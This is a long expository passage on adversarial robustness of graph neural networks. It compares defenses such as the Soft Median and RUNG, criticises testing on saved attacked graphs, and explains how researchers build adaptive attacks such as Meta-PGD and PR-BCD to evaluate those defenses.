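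Low temperatures reduce accuracy because the layer then ignores most of the genuine neighbors too. Geisler and colleagues measured the Soft Medoid's clean accuracy on Cora ML as 82.3 percent at $T = 1$, 79.5 percent at $T = 0.5$ and 77.0 percent at $T = 0.2$. The hard medoid, which keeps a single input, reached 72.4 percent.

### Why nodes with few neighbors need diffusion

A node with two neighbors has three inputs, counting itself, so three false edges are enough to match the number of genuine inputs. Even with fewer false edges, a robust estimator has few inputs to compare. If two inputs agree and two others agree on something else, their values don't show which pair is false. Cora ML has an average degree of about 4, so this problem affects a large share of its nodes.

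Geisler and colleagues therefore enlarged the neighborhoods with graph diffusion (GDC) before aggregating. They replaced the adjacency matrix with the personalized PageRank matrix

$$\Pi = \alpha\big(I - (1-\alpha)D^{-1}A\big)^{-1}.$$

Each entry in a node's row is the probability that a random walk starting there ends at a particular node. Before each step, the walk stops with probability $\alpha$; otherwise it moves to a random neighbor. With $\alpha = 0.15$, the value they used, the walk has a 15 percent chance of stopping at once, 12.75 percent after one step and 10.8 percent after two, so walks of three or more steps contribute more than 60 percent of the weight. A paper with two citations thus receives inputs from dozens of papers in the surrounding graph, and the Soft Medoid kept the 64 with the largest weights.

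Combining diffusion with the Soft Medoid improves robustness more than using either alone. In tests using robustness certificates, diffusion alone barely helped, and the Soft Medoid alone helped mainly nodes with many neighbors. But diffusion doesn't remove the problem of a false majority, because walks also cross false edges and bring in part of each false neighbor's surroundings. For weighted inputs, the breakdown result holds only if the false inputs have less total weight than the genuine ones.

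The method also takes longer to train. On Cora ML, one training epoch took 211 milliseconds with the Soft Medoid and diffusion, compared with 7 for a GCN with diffusion.

### Attacking the Soft Median

In their main comparison on Cora ML, Geisler and colleagues changed 10 percent of the edges with a memory-saving version of PGD. They computed the changes on an undefended GCN and applied the same changes to every model. PPRGo, one of the models below, is a GNN for very large graphs that aggregates only once, using PageRank weights.

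| Model | Clean | Attacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 82.7% | 64.5% |
| GCN with diffusion | 84.2% | 67.4% |
| PPRGo | 82.6% | 70.0% |
| SVD-GCN | 78.1% | 72.4% |
| Soft Median with diffusion | 82.4% | 75.2% |
| Soft Median in PPRGo | 82.1% | 77.0% |

The attack was adaptive only for the GCN. SVD-GCN scores 8 points above the GCN in the table, yet its accuracy collapsed when Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked it directly with half of this budget or less, so the Soft Median's lead is weak evidence of robustness. Almost half of PPRGo's lead over the GCN was also present without the Soft Median.

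Unlike most researchers who propose a defense, Geisler and colleagues also attacked their own defense, the Soft Median, directly. They concluded that the results support its robustness but also show how much adaptive attacks matter. Their local attack computes gradients through PPRGo's PageRank weights, so it needs no surrogate model. On a citation graph of 111 million papers, with a budget of 25 percent of the target's degree, the attack succeeded about 90 percent of the time against PPRGo and about 30 percent against its Soft Median version. On a graph of 2.4 million products, with a budget of 50 percent, the rates were about 90 percent and 1 percent.

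Soft-Median-GDC, the version with diffusion, preprocesses the graph with a hard filter that leaves some edges without a gradient, which hinders PGD. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore removed the filter while searching for edge flips and restored it to measure the damage. Their attack lowered the estimate of the model's robustness, but the model kept an advantage over the GCN.

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, later ran transfer and adaptive attacks on the same models, largely following the 2022 method. On Cora ML, with 10 percent of the edges changed after training, the Soft Median kept 79.0 percent accuracy under the transfer attack and 75.5 percent under the adaptive one. Its lead over the GCN shrank from 8.4 to 5.9 points. (Their Citeseer results can't show such a difference. The Soft Median's accuracies under transfer and adaptive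 attacks are identical at all five budgets, which looks like a copying error.)

### L1 smoothing and its bias

Hou and colleagues found in a first comparison that two architectures published in 2021, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN, did about as well as the Soft Median. They also showed that all three approximately solve the same kind of problem, although their layers look quite different.

Many GNNs in effect look for vectors $f_i$ that vary little along edges while staying close to starting vectors $f_i^{(0)}$, which an MLP computes from each node's features. They minimize

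$$\sum_{(i,j)\in E} \rho(y_{ij}) + \lambda \sum_i \big\|f_i - f_i^{(0)}\big\|^2.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the distance between the vectors of nodes $i$ and $j$, each divided by the square root of its node's degree ($d_i$ or $d_j$).

The penalty $\rho$ determines how the model treats an edge between unlike nodes. The squared penalty $\rho(y) = y^2$ gives APPNP, a GNN that first runs an MLP and then spreads its outputs over the graph. The same penalty with $\lambda = 0$ gives the averaging step of a GCN. TWIRLS uses $\rho(y) = y$. ElasticGNN uses a sum of squared and unsquared differences, and is nearly the same as TWIRLS when the squared part is zero.

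Hou and colleagues call all of these methods L1-based, after the norm that adds up absolute values. The Soft Median belongs to this group because a median minimizes the sum of absolute distances to the data, while a mean minimizes the sum of squared distances.

The slope of the penalty determines how strongly an edge pulls its two nodes together. With a squared penalty, the pull grows with the distance between the nodes, so a very different false neighbor does the most harm. With an L1 penalty, every neighbor pulls equally hard at any distance. This limits the effect of one false edge, but distant false neighbors still pull on the node, and their effects add up.

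Suppose the genuine neighbors have the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, so their median is 1. The first four false neighbors at 9 each raise the median by 0.25, to 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2. With the fifth, half of the values are false, and the median jumps to 5.5. The estimate is biased long before it breaks down, and the bias grows with every added edge. This effect was hidden in the first example because the values were tightly grouped.

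Unlike a pure L1 estimate, the Soft Median gives distant neighbors almost no weight. But it measures distance from the median, which the false neighbors have shifted. With two false neighbors and a temperature of 1, the median is 1.5 and the Soft Median is 1.25, even though the false values themselves contribute almost nothing.

Hou and colleagues checked the argument with simulated points in a plane. They drew genuine points around (0, 0) and outliers around (8, 8), and raised the share of outliers from 15 to 30 and then 45 percent. The mean moved far from the genuine center. The L1 estimate stayed closer at first but drifted as the share of outliers grew.

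### RUNG

Their remedy, Robust Unbiased Aggregation (RUNG), uses a penalty that stops growing at a chosen distance $\gamma$. Statisticians call it the minimax concave penalty (MCP):

$$\rho_\gamma(y) = \begin{cases} y - \dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y < \gamma,\\[2mm] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } y \ge \gamma.\end{cases}$$

The penalty's slope is $1 - y/\gamma$ up to $\gamma$ and zero beyond. Nearby neighbors pull almost as hard as under an L1 penalty, more distant ones pull less, and those beyond $\gamma$ don't pull at all.

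This penalty is hard to minimize directly, so RUNG repeatedly replaces it with a simpler one. At the current distance $y$ of each edge, it substitutes a squared penalty with a weight $W$, chosen so that both penalties have the same slope:

$$2Wy = 1 - \frac{y}{\gamma} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad W = \frac12\left(\frac1y - \frac1\gamma\right).$$

For distances beyond $\gamma$ the weight is zero. The factor ½ makes no difference if $\lambda$ changes to match, so Hou and colleagues usually write the weight as

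$$W_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{y_{ij}} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\right).$$

With the weights fixed, the problem is quadratic. Holding a node's neighbors in place and setting the derivative to zero gives the node's new vector:

$$f_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_{j} W_{ij}\, f_j/\sqrt{d_i d_j} + \lambda f_i^{(0)}}{\sum_{j} W_{ij}/d_i + \lambda}.$$

The sums run over the neighbors of node $i$. RUNG does this for all nodes at once, recomputes the distances and weights, and repeats. Each round is one layer, and Hou and colleagues used ten. They proved that no round increases the original objective, so the method doesn't need a step size. Ordinary gradient descent was slow with a small step size and unstable with a large one.

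The table compares an edge's weight and pull under the three penalties, leaving out constant factors and using $\gamma = 3$. The pull is the weight multiplied by the distance.

| Distance | Squared: weight, pull | L1: weight, pull | MCP: weight, pull |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 2, 1 | 1.67, 0.83 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 0.5, 1 | 0.17, 0.33 |
| 8 | 1, 8 | 0.125, 1 | 0, 0 |

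Like GNNGuard, RUNG gives dissimilar neighbors low weights and removes some of them entirely. But RUNG derives its weights from an explicit objective, and if all of a node's edges have zero weight, the update returns the MLP's output, $f_i^{(0)}$. A RUNG model that cuts every suspicious edge should therefore do about as well as an MLP.

RUNG also benefits from having no trained weights between its aggregation steps. When Hou and colleagues built the same edge weights into a GCN, accuracy on Cora ML with 40 percent of the edges changed was 56.5 percent, compared with 65.1 percent for RUNG. Each GCN layer transforms the vectors before the next comparison, so two nodes that are far apart in one layer may be close in the next, and a false edge removed in the first layer can return.

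### RUNG under its authors' attacks

Hou and colleagues tested RUNG mainly with adaptive PGD attacks on trained models and averaged over five random splits of the data. These are the accuracies on the target nodes in Cora ML under local attacks, with budgets as a share of the target's degree:

| Model | Clean | 20% | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 82.7 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
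| Pro-GNN | 84.7 | 47.3 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GNNGuard | 82.7 | 44.0 | 30.7 | 14.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Soft Median | 80.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| TWIRLS | 83.3 | 71.3 | 60.7 | 36.0 | 20.7 | 12.0 |
| RUNG with L1 penalty | 84.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 53.3 | 22.0 | 14.0 |
| RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| MLP | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |

The L1 models perform similarly at small budgets, and far better than the GCN. (ElasticGNN is missing because Hou and colleagues didn't know how to attack it adaptively, so the evidence for including it in this group comes from transferred attacks.) The Soft Median's accuracy then drops from 46.7 percent at a budget of 100 percent to 8.0 percent at a budget of 150 percent, which is roughly where the breakdown point would predict a collapse. At 100 percent, a target still has one more genuine input than false ones,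 because it is one of its own inputs. At 150 percent, the false inputs are usually in the majority. The diffusion weights make this count only approximate.

RUNG's accuracy hardly falls as the attack budget rises past 50 percent, but by then it no longer beats the MLP. At 100 percent it is 1.9 points below the MLP, a gap well within the uncertainty of both figures (±10.6 points for RUNG and ±6.4 for the MLP). Against a strong local attack, RUNG therefore mainly keeps accuracy from falling much below that of a model that doesn't use the graph.

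Global attacks leave more of the graph's benefit intact. The budgets here are shares of all edges in Cora ML:

| Model | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 85.0 | 75.3 | 69.6 | 60.9 | 54.2 | 48.4 |
| Soft Median | 85.0 | 78.6 | 75.5 | 69.5 | 62.8 | 58.1 |
| TWIRLS | 84.2 | 77.3 | 72.9 | 66.9 | 62.4 | 58.7 |
| RUNG | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 65.1 |
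| MLP | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

At budgets of 5 and 10 percent, RUNG and the Soft Median are practically level. RUNG's advantage appears at larger budgets, as the bias argument predicts, and at 40 percent it reaches 65.1 percent, the same as the MLP to within 0.1 points. (Adversarial training raised this to 69.1 percent.)

The results on Citeseer are less favorable, because the GCN's lead over the MLP is smaller there. Under global attacks, RUNG's accuracy fell slightly below the MLP's 67.7 percent at a budget of 20 percent, and to 65.3 percent at a budget of 40 percent. Under local attacks it ended at 61.3 percent, 8 points below the MLP. At local budgets of 20 and 50 percent, the L1 version of RUNG was about 4 points more accurate than the MCP version.

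On the much larger arXiv graph, with 10 percent of the edges changed, RUNG had an accuracy of 61.2 percent, compared with 50.1 percent for the Soft Median and 41.8 percent for the GCN.

### Zero weights and hidden gradients

Hou and colleagues ran all of these attacks on their own defense, but RUNG's zero weights can produce misleading gradients for an attack. If two unlinked nodes are farther apart than $\gamma$, a new edge between them has a weight of zero. The edge still affects the nodes' degrees, but its gradient carries no information about the false neighbor's vector, so PGD is unlikely to add it.

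As with GNNGuard, the distances depend on hidden vectors that change during the attack. A few false neighbors just inside $\gamma$ may pull the target toward another class, and nodes of that class that were initially too far away may then fall within $\gamma$. PGD can miss such a combination of edges.

Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend switching off thresholds during the search for an attack so that every edge has a gradient. An attacker could search with a very large $\gamma$, which turns RUNG into its L1 version, and then measure the damage with the real $\gamma$. Hou and colleagues describe the usual PGD attack, without this step.

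They also attacked RUNG with flips computed on each of the other GNNs, including the Soft Median and TWIRLS, whose weights never reach zero. If hidden gradients had badly weakened the direct attack, some of these transferred attacks should have done more damage, but all of them did less. This is some evidence that the direct attack was not badly weakened, but it is not conclusive, because the other models had different trained parameters, which can make a transferred attack weaker. Even flips computed on a second RUNG model were slightly weaker than a direct attack.

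Two other findings fit either explanation. The edges that PGD chose against RUNG joined nodes with small differences. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that RUNG forces the attacker to use less harmful edges, but a search that gets no useful gradient for pairs with large differences would choose the same edges. They also found that with $\gamma = 0.5$, RUNG kept more than 70 percent accuracy on Cora when the attack changed 50 or 60 percent of the edges. A smaller $\gamma$ both removes more harmful edges and hides more gradients, so either effect could explain this result.

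The poisoning results may also overstate RUNG's robustness. On Citeseer, with 40 percent of the edges changed, RUNG had 69.7 percent accuracy when it trained on the attacked graph and 65.3 percent when the attack came after training. The GCN, by contrast, had lower accuracy under poisoning (37.9 percent) than when the attack came after training (41.2 percent). Perhaps edge flips that work against one trained RUNG model lose much of their effect on a retrained one, as happened with Pro-GNN. If so, an attack that uses several models with different seeds could do more harm.

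The greedy brute-force attack from the 2022 study could check the evasion results directly, because it is local and doesn't use gradients. It makes one flip per round. On Cora ML, a target has 2,484 possible neighbors, so attacking a paper with four citations at a budget of 200 percent takes eight rounds and fewer than 20,000 runs of a small network. Because the attack is greedy, it can still miss combinations of edges, but zero weights can't make it miss a flip that is harmful on its own.

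## Testing on fixed, already attacked graphs, and why it misled

Hou and colleagues computed most of their attacks on RUNG itself, which is rare in this field. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 papers proposing robust GNNs and found that almost none used adaptive attacks. In the usual test, a researcher computes an attack on an undefended GCN, or on the linearized GCN inside Nettack and Metattack, and saves the altered graph. Every defense in the comparison then trains on that saved graph.

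Metattack retrains its surrogate after every flip, so changing 25 percent of the edges in Cora takes 1,267 rounds. Running the attack once and sharing the attacked graph saves others from repeating that computation. It also makes results from different papers comparable, because every defense is tested on the same false edges.

### How the procedure spread

*DeepRobust* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) presents a code library of the same name with attacks and defenses for images and graphs. The graph part contains nine attacks, four defenses, the common citation graphs, and some graphs that have already been attacked. One tutorial in the manual runs Metattack on a linearized GCN for Cora and keeps the altered adjacency matrix. Another loads an attacked version of Cora from a file and trains Jaccard-GCN on it, along with a plain GCN for comparison. Neither tutorial uses an attack that takes the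 Jaccard filter into account.

Wei Jin and Jiliang Tang, who worked on the library, also worked on Pro-GNN, and the attacked graphs from the Pro-GNN experiments became public too. In 2026, Wang and colleagues listed the accuracies of a GCN and Pro-GNN on Cora when Metattack changed 0, 15 and 25 percent of the edges. All six numbers match, to the decimal place, those that Jin and colleagues reported in 2020, and so do the results for both models on the other three graphs at 25 percent. Presumably Wang and colleagues copied the older figures, which makes the comparison fair only if the new method runs on the same attacked graphs.

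*Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) set common rules because earlier papers had used different datasets, splits and limits on the attacker. It has public leaderboards and started with twelve attacks and five defenses. The attacker knows the graph and the training labels and can query the model a limited number of times, but doesn't know the model or the defense. The benchmark made transfer attacks the official test, but it didn't make the attacked graphs from the DeepRobust tutorials standard, because those use poisoning and all of its own attacks are evasion attacks.

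Zheng and colleagues were aware of the main objection, that attackers may know something about the defense. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design is public, and write that a general defense should keep some of its robustness in that case. They responded by running each attack against many defenses and each defense against many attacks. This favors defenses that work against a variety of attacks, but none of the attacks is designed for the defense it is tested against.

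### What the saved graph can't test

An attacked graph saved in 2020 can't have been tailored to a defense from 2026. The attacker chose the changes that worked best against a GCN, and the new defense may have different weaknesses. SVD-GCN is the clearest example. It did well against Nettack but collapsed when the attacker connected high-degree nodes, which a GCN-based attack has little reason to do.

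The problem gets worse when researchers test a defense with the same attack they studied to design it. Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN both began with observations about Nettack's changes, so testing them with Nettack mainly measures how well they filter out Nettack's edges.

The invented example from the first section shows how little a defense's success on a fixed, already attacked graph can mean. Paper $v$ has a score of +0.20, where a positive score means "theory". Nettack adds an edge from $v$ to a neural networks paper that has a score of −1.0 and shares no words with $v$. Suppose the defense deletes only edges like this one and keeps all the genuine ones. An adaptive attacker instead chooses a neural networks paper with a score of −0.9, the same number of links as the first, and one word in common with $v$.

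| Graph | Score of $v$, GCN | Score of $v$, GCN with filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| With Nettack's edge | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| With the adaptive attacker's edge | −0.03 | −0.03 |

On the saved graph, the filter undoes the attack completely, and it would do so even if Nettack had added a hundred such edges. Raising the budget therefore wouldn't reveal the weakness, which the adaptive attacker can still exploit with only one edge.

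Tuning can produce the same effect unintentionally. A researcher who tries ten thresholds and keeps the one with the best accuracy on an attacked graph will tend to pick one that separates that graph's false edges from its real ones. The GRAND paper, for example, searched for a new number of propagation steps at each attack strength. Many defenses did poorly with their published settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues looked for better ones before running their adaptive attacks. Researchers have also developed most defenses on the same two graphs, Cora ML and Citeseer, and a setting that works there may fail elsewhere.

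Finally, a saved graph contains only one of a huge number of possible sets of edge changes, and averaging over ten training runs doesn't help with this. If all ten runs use the same attacked graph, the standard deviation measures how much the result depends on the training seed, not how the defense would do against a different set of changes.

### The precedent in image classification

Researchers on image classifiers had made the same mistake and corrected it before any of the seven GNN defenses appeared. Mujkanovic and colleagues consider the turning point to be a 2017 paper by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. It examined ten methods for detecting manipulated images and showed that an attacker could easily evade all of them. Like the edge filters, these detectors look for signs that distinguish an attacker's changes from ordinary data.

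In 2018, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine more defenses in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and broke seven that relied on obfuscated gradients. Such defenses prevent the attacker from computing useful gradients, but the harmful inputs still exist.

Thermometer encoding, one of the image defenses in DeepRobust, shows how this can happen. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of 1s and 0s. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A brightness of 0.68 gives the same row, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. At 0.71 the row gains a seventh 1, and the network's output may change. The standard way around this is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the real encoding to compute the output but replaces it with a smooth function when computing gradients.

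DeepRobust included BPDA in its image part in 2020. Its graph part had nothing comparable, although Jaccard-GCN's threshold and SVD-GCN's decomposition cause gradient problems similar to those BPDA works around. Graph researchers mostly didn't use the method, even though it was available in the same library.

An adaptive attack can also fail because of poor design. Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed this for images in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The first versions of the attacks on Pro-GNN and GRAND both failed, which confirmed it for graphs.

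The general lesson carried over from images to graphs, but the attacks had to change. A pixel can become slightly brighter, whereas an edge is either present or absent, so PGD has to convert its fractional edges back into whole ones. An attacker can also usually change one image without affecting the prediction for any other, but one new edge can change the predictions for many nodes, and some of these changes may help the defender. A global attack therefore has to find one set of edges that works for the whole test set.

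This makes saved graphs an even weaker test than saved images. To score well on a thousand attacked images, a defense has to withstand most of a thousand separate attacks. A graph from a global attack contains only one joint attack, however many test nodes it has.

### The case for transfer tests

Zheng and colleagues argue that companies usually deploy a model without revealing it, so an attacker has to work without its parameters. For a fraud detection system with secret parameters, accuracy under a transfer attack may be closer to what its owner will see than accuracy against an attacker with full knowledge.

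But an attacker can know a lot without knowing the parameters. Someone who suspects a Jaccard filter only has to avoid connecting nodes that share no words, and the benchmark allows queries that could confirm the suspicion. Testing with an attack on a plain GCN therefore underestimates what an attacker who has read the literature could do. A more realistic black-box test would let the attacker build a copy of the suspected defense, train it on the same graph, and transfer the attack from the copy to the real model.

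Transfer tests are also useful because failing one is enough to show that a defense is not robust. RGCN had already failed one in Zhang and Zitnik's 2020 results, where it did slightly worse on Cora than the undefended GCN against Nettack's edges. A test on saved graphs takes minutes, so it is a sensible first check, but a defense that passes still needs a harder test. Mujkanovic and colleagues released the graphs from their own attacks for use in such checks.

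### Defense papers from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers show how far testing has changed since the 2022 study, but there are too few of them to estimate how common adaptive attacks have become.

| Defense | Attacks in the test | Were they computed on the defended model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spade pruning, 2025 | False edges between similar papers of different classes | No, on a GCN trained on the unpruned graph |
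| GJDNet, 2026 | Min-Max, Nettack, random changes | Not stated |
| RGDM, 2026 | Metattack, Nettack, PGD | No, but an additional Metattack took parts of the defense into account |
| SepAT, 2026 | The feature attack also used in training | Apparently yes, but only this attack |

*GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from measurements of Min-Max, the poisoning version of PGD. This attack adds edges between dissimilar nodes on graphs where linked nodes are similar, and between similar nodes on graphs where linked nodes differ. GJDNet therefore maps each node's features into several smaller spaces, compares neighbors in each space, and filters out those with unusual similarities. It also trains the network to gather each class in a compact sphere, and can reject nodes that fall outside all spheres.

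The main test again uses Min-Max. Cui and colleagues define robustness as performance on the worst graph for the model being tested, but they don't say which model they used to compute the attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues had noticed the same gap in older papers, and concluded that researchers who name PGD without further explanation almost certainly attacked a plain GCN.

These are some of the results on Cora:

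| Model | Clean | 25% of edges changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 83.3% | 73.9% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 83.7% | 74.2% |
| SVD-GCN | 82.7% | 74.1% |
| GJDNet | 85.6% | 77.7% |

The attack is weak. It lowers the GCN's accuracy by about 9 points, whereas Metattack lowered it by 36 points in the Pro-GNN experiments, with the same budget on a graph of the same size. It also doesn't distinguish broken defenses from working ones. SVD-GCN does as well as the GCN here, although its accuracy collapsed under an adaptive attack.

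GJDNet leads the undefended GCN by 3.8 points at the largest attack budget, but much of that lead, 2.4 points, is already present on the clean graph. On Citeseer the lead shrinks from 4.2 to 2.4 points, so GJDNet loses more accuracy under the attack than the GCN does.

An adaptive attacker could try to exploit several features of the filter. It doesn't run on nodes with too few neighbors, and accuracy on Cora was best when the minimum was seven. The average Cora node has about four neighbors, so an attacker could add two false edges to a typical node without activating the filter. At that setting, the filter also tolerates neighbors whose cosine similarity differs from the local threshold by up to 0.8. According to the paper's equations, the filter affects only an intermediate step, and the final aggregation uses every edge again, with weights that add up to 1 across the smaller spaces. Cui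 and colleagues report no attack that tries to exploit these features, so it is unknown whether one could cause a large loss of accuracy.

*SepAT*, which defends against changes to features instead of edges, has a different problem. In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) derive a formula for the most damaging change to the features of a simplified GCN. This change moves every node's features along the same line, by an amount proportional to the square root of the node's degree, counting its self-link. The network's weights determine the line's direction, so the attack adapts to the model. SepAT recomputes the change at every training step and penalizes the network if the change affects its output.

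Under this attack, SepAT raised accuracy from 16.0 to 41.3 percent on Cora and from 40.6 to 42.6 percent on Pubmed. Mafi and colleagues call these figures worst-case accuracy, but their experiments include a stronger attack. With the same budget on Pubmed, PGD lowered an undefended GCN's accuracy by 64.1 points, compared with 43.7 points for the formula. On Cora-ML the drops were 76.2 and 57.4 points. They don't report SepAT's accuracy under PGD, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested it against adaptive attacks in other directions.

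## How to build an attack that takes the defense into account

Mujkanovic and colleagues wrote up their method as a procedure that other researchers can use to test a new defense. It has six steps and a final measurement:

1. Find out how the defense works. A filter that runs before training calls for a different attack than an extra loss term or a new way of combining neighbors.
2. Probe it cheaply, with edge flips from an attack on a similar model or with an attack that needs no gradients.
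3. Run a gradient attack on the defended model itself.
4. Find the parts of the defense that give missing or unusable gradients, and replace them or switch them off during the search.
5. Choose an attack loss that rises when more nodes are misclassified.
6. Tune the attack's own settings, such as its step size and number of steps.
7. Measure the damage on the complete defense, with every part switched back on.

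In the fourth step, an attacker can search for edge flips on a simplified copy of the defense, because the last step checks whether those flips lower the real defense's accuracy. A poor simplification makes the attack weaker, but it can't make the defense look less robust than it is.

### Trying every flip

The quickest way to test a defense is to reuse edge flips that broke a related one. For local attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues also wrote Greedy Brute Force, which needs no gradients. In each round, it tries every edge flip at the target node or one of its neighbors. It runs the defended model on each altered graph and keeps the flip that raises the attack loss most. The attack ends when the model misclassifies the target or the budget runs out.

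In a model that passes messages twice, these flips include nearly all those that can affect the target. The exception arises because a GCN weights messages by degree, so a new edge at a paper two links away changes the weight of that paper's message. Mujkanovic and colleagues left such flips out because they doubt that one is ever the most damaging choice.

The number of model runs grows with the product of the budget, the number of nodes and the target's degree. A paper in Cora ML with four neighbors has about 12,400 candidate edge flips, so at a budget of 200 percent of its degree, eight rounds take roughly 100,000 runs. That is feasible for a small network, but not for a defense with slow preprocessing. Mujkanovic and colleagues skipped Soft-Median-GDC because they would have had to recompute its PageRank weights for every flip.

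### Gradients through the training run

A global attack on Cora ML has about 3.09 million possible edge flips in every round, too many to try one by one, so the attacker needs gradients. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest starting with the fast gradient attack (FGA), which needs only one gradient computation, so the attacker can quickly check whether an idea works. They suggest trying PGD next. Against the GCN, they ran PGD for 200 steps and drew 100 sample graphs at the end.

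For poisoning, the attacker can run an evasion attack and retrain the model on the altered graph. An attack that follows gradients through the training itself is almost always stronger. Training with gradient descent is a chain of small updates:

$$\theta_k = \theta_{k-1} - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_{k-1}}(\tilde A, X),\, y\big), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

Every update uses the attacked graph $\tilde A$, so the final weights $\theta_K$ are a long but differentiable function of $\tilde A$. Writing out all the updates and differentiating through them is called unrolling.

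Suppose a model with one weight $\theta$ predicts $a\theta$ on a graph with one edge of strength $a$, and the correct value is 1. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ and takes two steps of size 0.5 on the loss $\tfrac12(a\theta-1)^2$. The weight is $0.5a$ after the first step and $a - a^3/4$ after the second, so at $a = 1$ the model predicts 0.75. An evasion attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and finds that the prediction changes by 0.75 per unit of $a$. A poisoning attacker also counts the change in $\theta$, which adds 0.25, for a total of 1. In a real GNN, this extra term can change which edges look most harmful.

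Unrolling takes a lot of memory because the attacker must store the intermediate results of every training step. Mujkanovic and colleagues limited training to 100 steps when they ran Metattack on the GCN. Zügner and Günnemann had already found that Metattack works with very few training steps, which could help on larger graphs.

### Meta-PGD

Mujkanovic and colleagues combined unrolled training with PGD and called the result Meta-PGD. The matrix $P$ holds the fractional changes to the graph, and $\Pi$ is the projection onto the budget:

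$$P^{(t)} = \Pi\Big(P^{(t-1)} + \alpha_t \nabla_P\, \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta(P)}(A + P^{(t-1)}, X),\, y\big)\Big), \qquad \theta(P) = \text{train}\big(A + P^{(t-1)}\big).$$

The attack runs as follows:

1. Choose the starting changes $P^{(0)}$. Xu and colleagues had suggested zeros for PGD, but a zero start can keep Meta-PGD from converging, so the attacker can begin with flips found on another model.
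2. Train the model from its initial weights on the graph $A + P^{(t-1)}$.
3. Compute the attack loss of the trained model, follow its gradient back through the whole training run to $P$, and take a step of size $\alpha_t$.
4. Project the result onto the budget, as in ordinary PGD.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the chosen number of rounds.
6. Sample 100 whole graphs, again as in ordinary PGD, and keep the one with the highest attack loss.

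Without the second step, and with the weights fixed at their clean values, this is ordinary PGD.

Metattack uses the same kind of gradient but permanently makes one flip per round. Suppose the budget is two flips. Flip A alone raises the loss by 0.5, and B or C alone raises it by 0.3. A together with B or C raises it by 0.6, but B and C together raise it by 1.0. The greedy attacker takes A first and raises the loss by 0.6 in total. PGD can lower a flip's weight after raising it. If the relaxed loss interpolates between these values and the step size is 1, A's weight climbs to 0.84 after two steps, then falls as B and C gain weight together. After eight steps, A's weight is 0 and the other two are at 1.

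Metattack is greedy, so one run with a large budget also gives the attacks for all smaller budgets, whereas Meta-PGD needs a separate run for each.

### Large graphs

PGD stores a number for every pair of nodes, which takes around 20 GB of memory on Pubmed. For the arXiv graph, the adjacency matrix alone would take about 115 GB. Geisler and colleagues solved this with projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), the memory-saving version of PGD that they used to test the Soft Median.

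PR-BCD works on only a random block of node pairs at a time. It takes a gradient step on the pairs' weights and projects them onto the budget. It then replaces the pairs whose weight has fallen to zero with new random pairs. If more than half of the block still has positive weight, it replaces the half with the lowest weights instead. After a set number of rounds, it stops drawing new pairs, fine-tunes the weights of the remaining ones with a shrinking step size, and samples whole edges as PGD does.

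With a block of one million node pairs and 200 rounds, an attack on arXiv examines at most 200 million of about 14 billion pairs, or 1.4 percent. That can be enough because many different flips do similar damage. On Cora ML, where ordinary PGD is also possible, PR-BCD did just as well. Changing 10 percent of the edges lowered the GCN's accuracy to 64.5 percent with PR-BCD and 66.2 percent with PGD. Block size matters more on larger graphs, though more rounds can make up for a small block.

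Training a GCN on arXiv and attacking it took less than two minutes. Changing about 2 percent of the edges in a graph of 2.4 million products reduced accuracy to below 60 percent, roughly the level of an MLP.

*Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) combines Meta-PGD with PR-BCD so that direct poisoning attacks also scale to larger graphs. Another extension limits the number of edge flips at each node.

### Repairing the gradients

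A gradient attack can fail on a weak defense if some part of the model gives no gradient or a misleading one. These are the problems that Mujkanovic and colleagues ran into and the repairs they used:

| Problem | Effect on the attack | Repair during the search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard threshold | Edges below the cutoff have no gradient | Switch the cutoff off or let gradients pass around it |
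| Weights that exist only for current neighbors | New edges have no gradient | Compute a weight for every pair of nodes |
| Division by tiny numbers, square roots near zero | Gradients become enormous | Raise the small constant that guards the operation |
| Unstable matrix decomposition | A small change to the graph gives a very different gradient | Use a simpler function with stable gradients |
| Random choices during training | The same flip looks harmful in one run and harmless in the next | Use the same random seed in every round |
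| Flips that work on only one trained model | The damage disappears after retraining | Attack several models with different seeds in turn |
| A loss term that hinders the search and protects little | The search is slow or stalls | Leave the term out |
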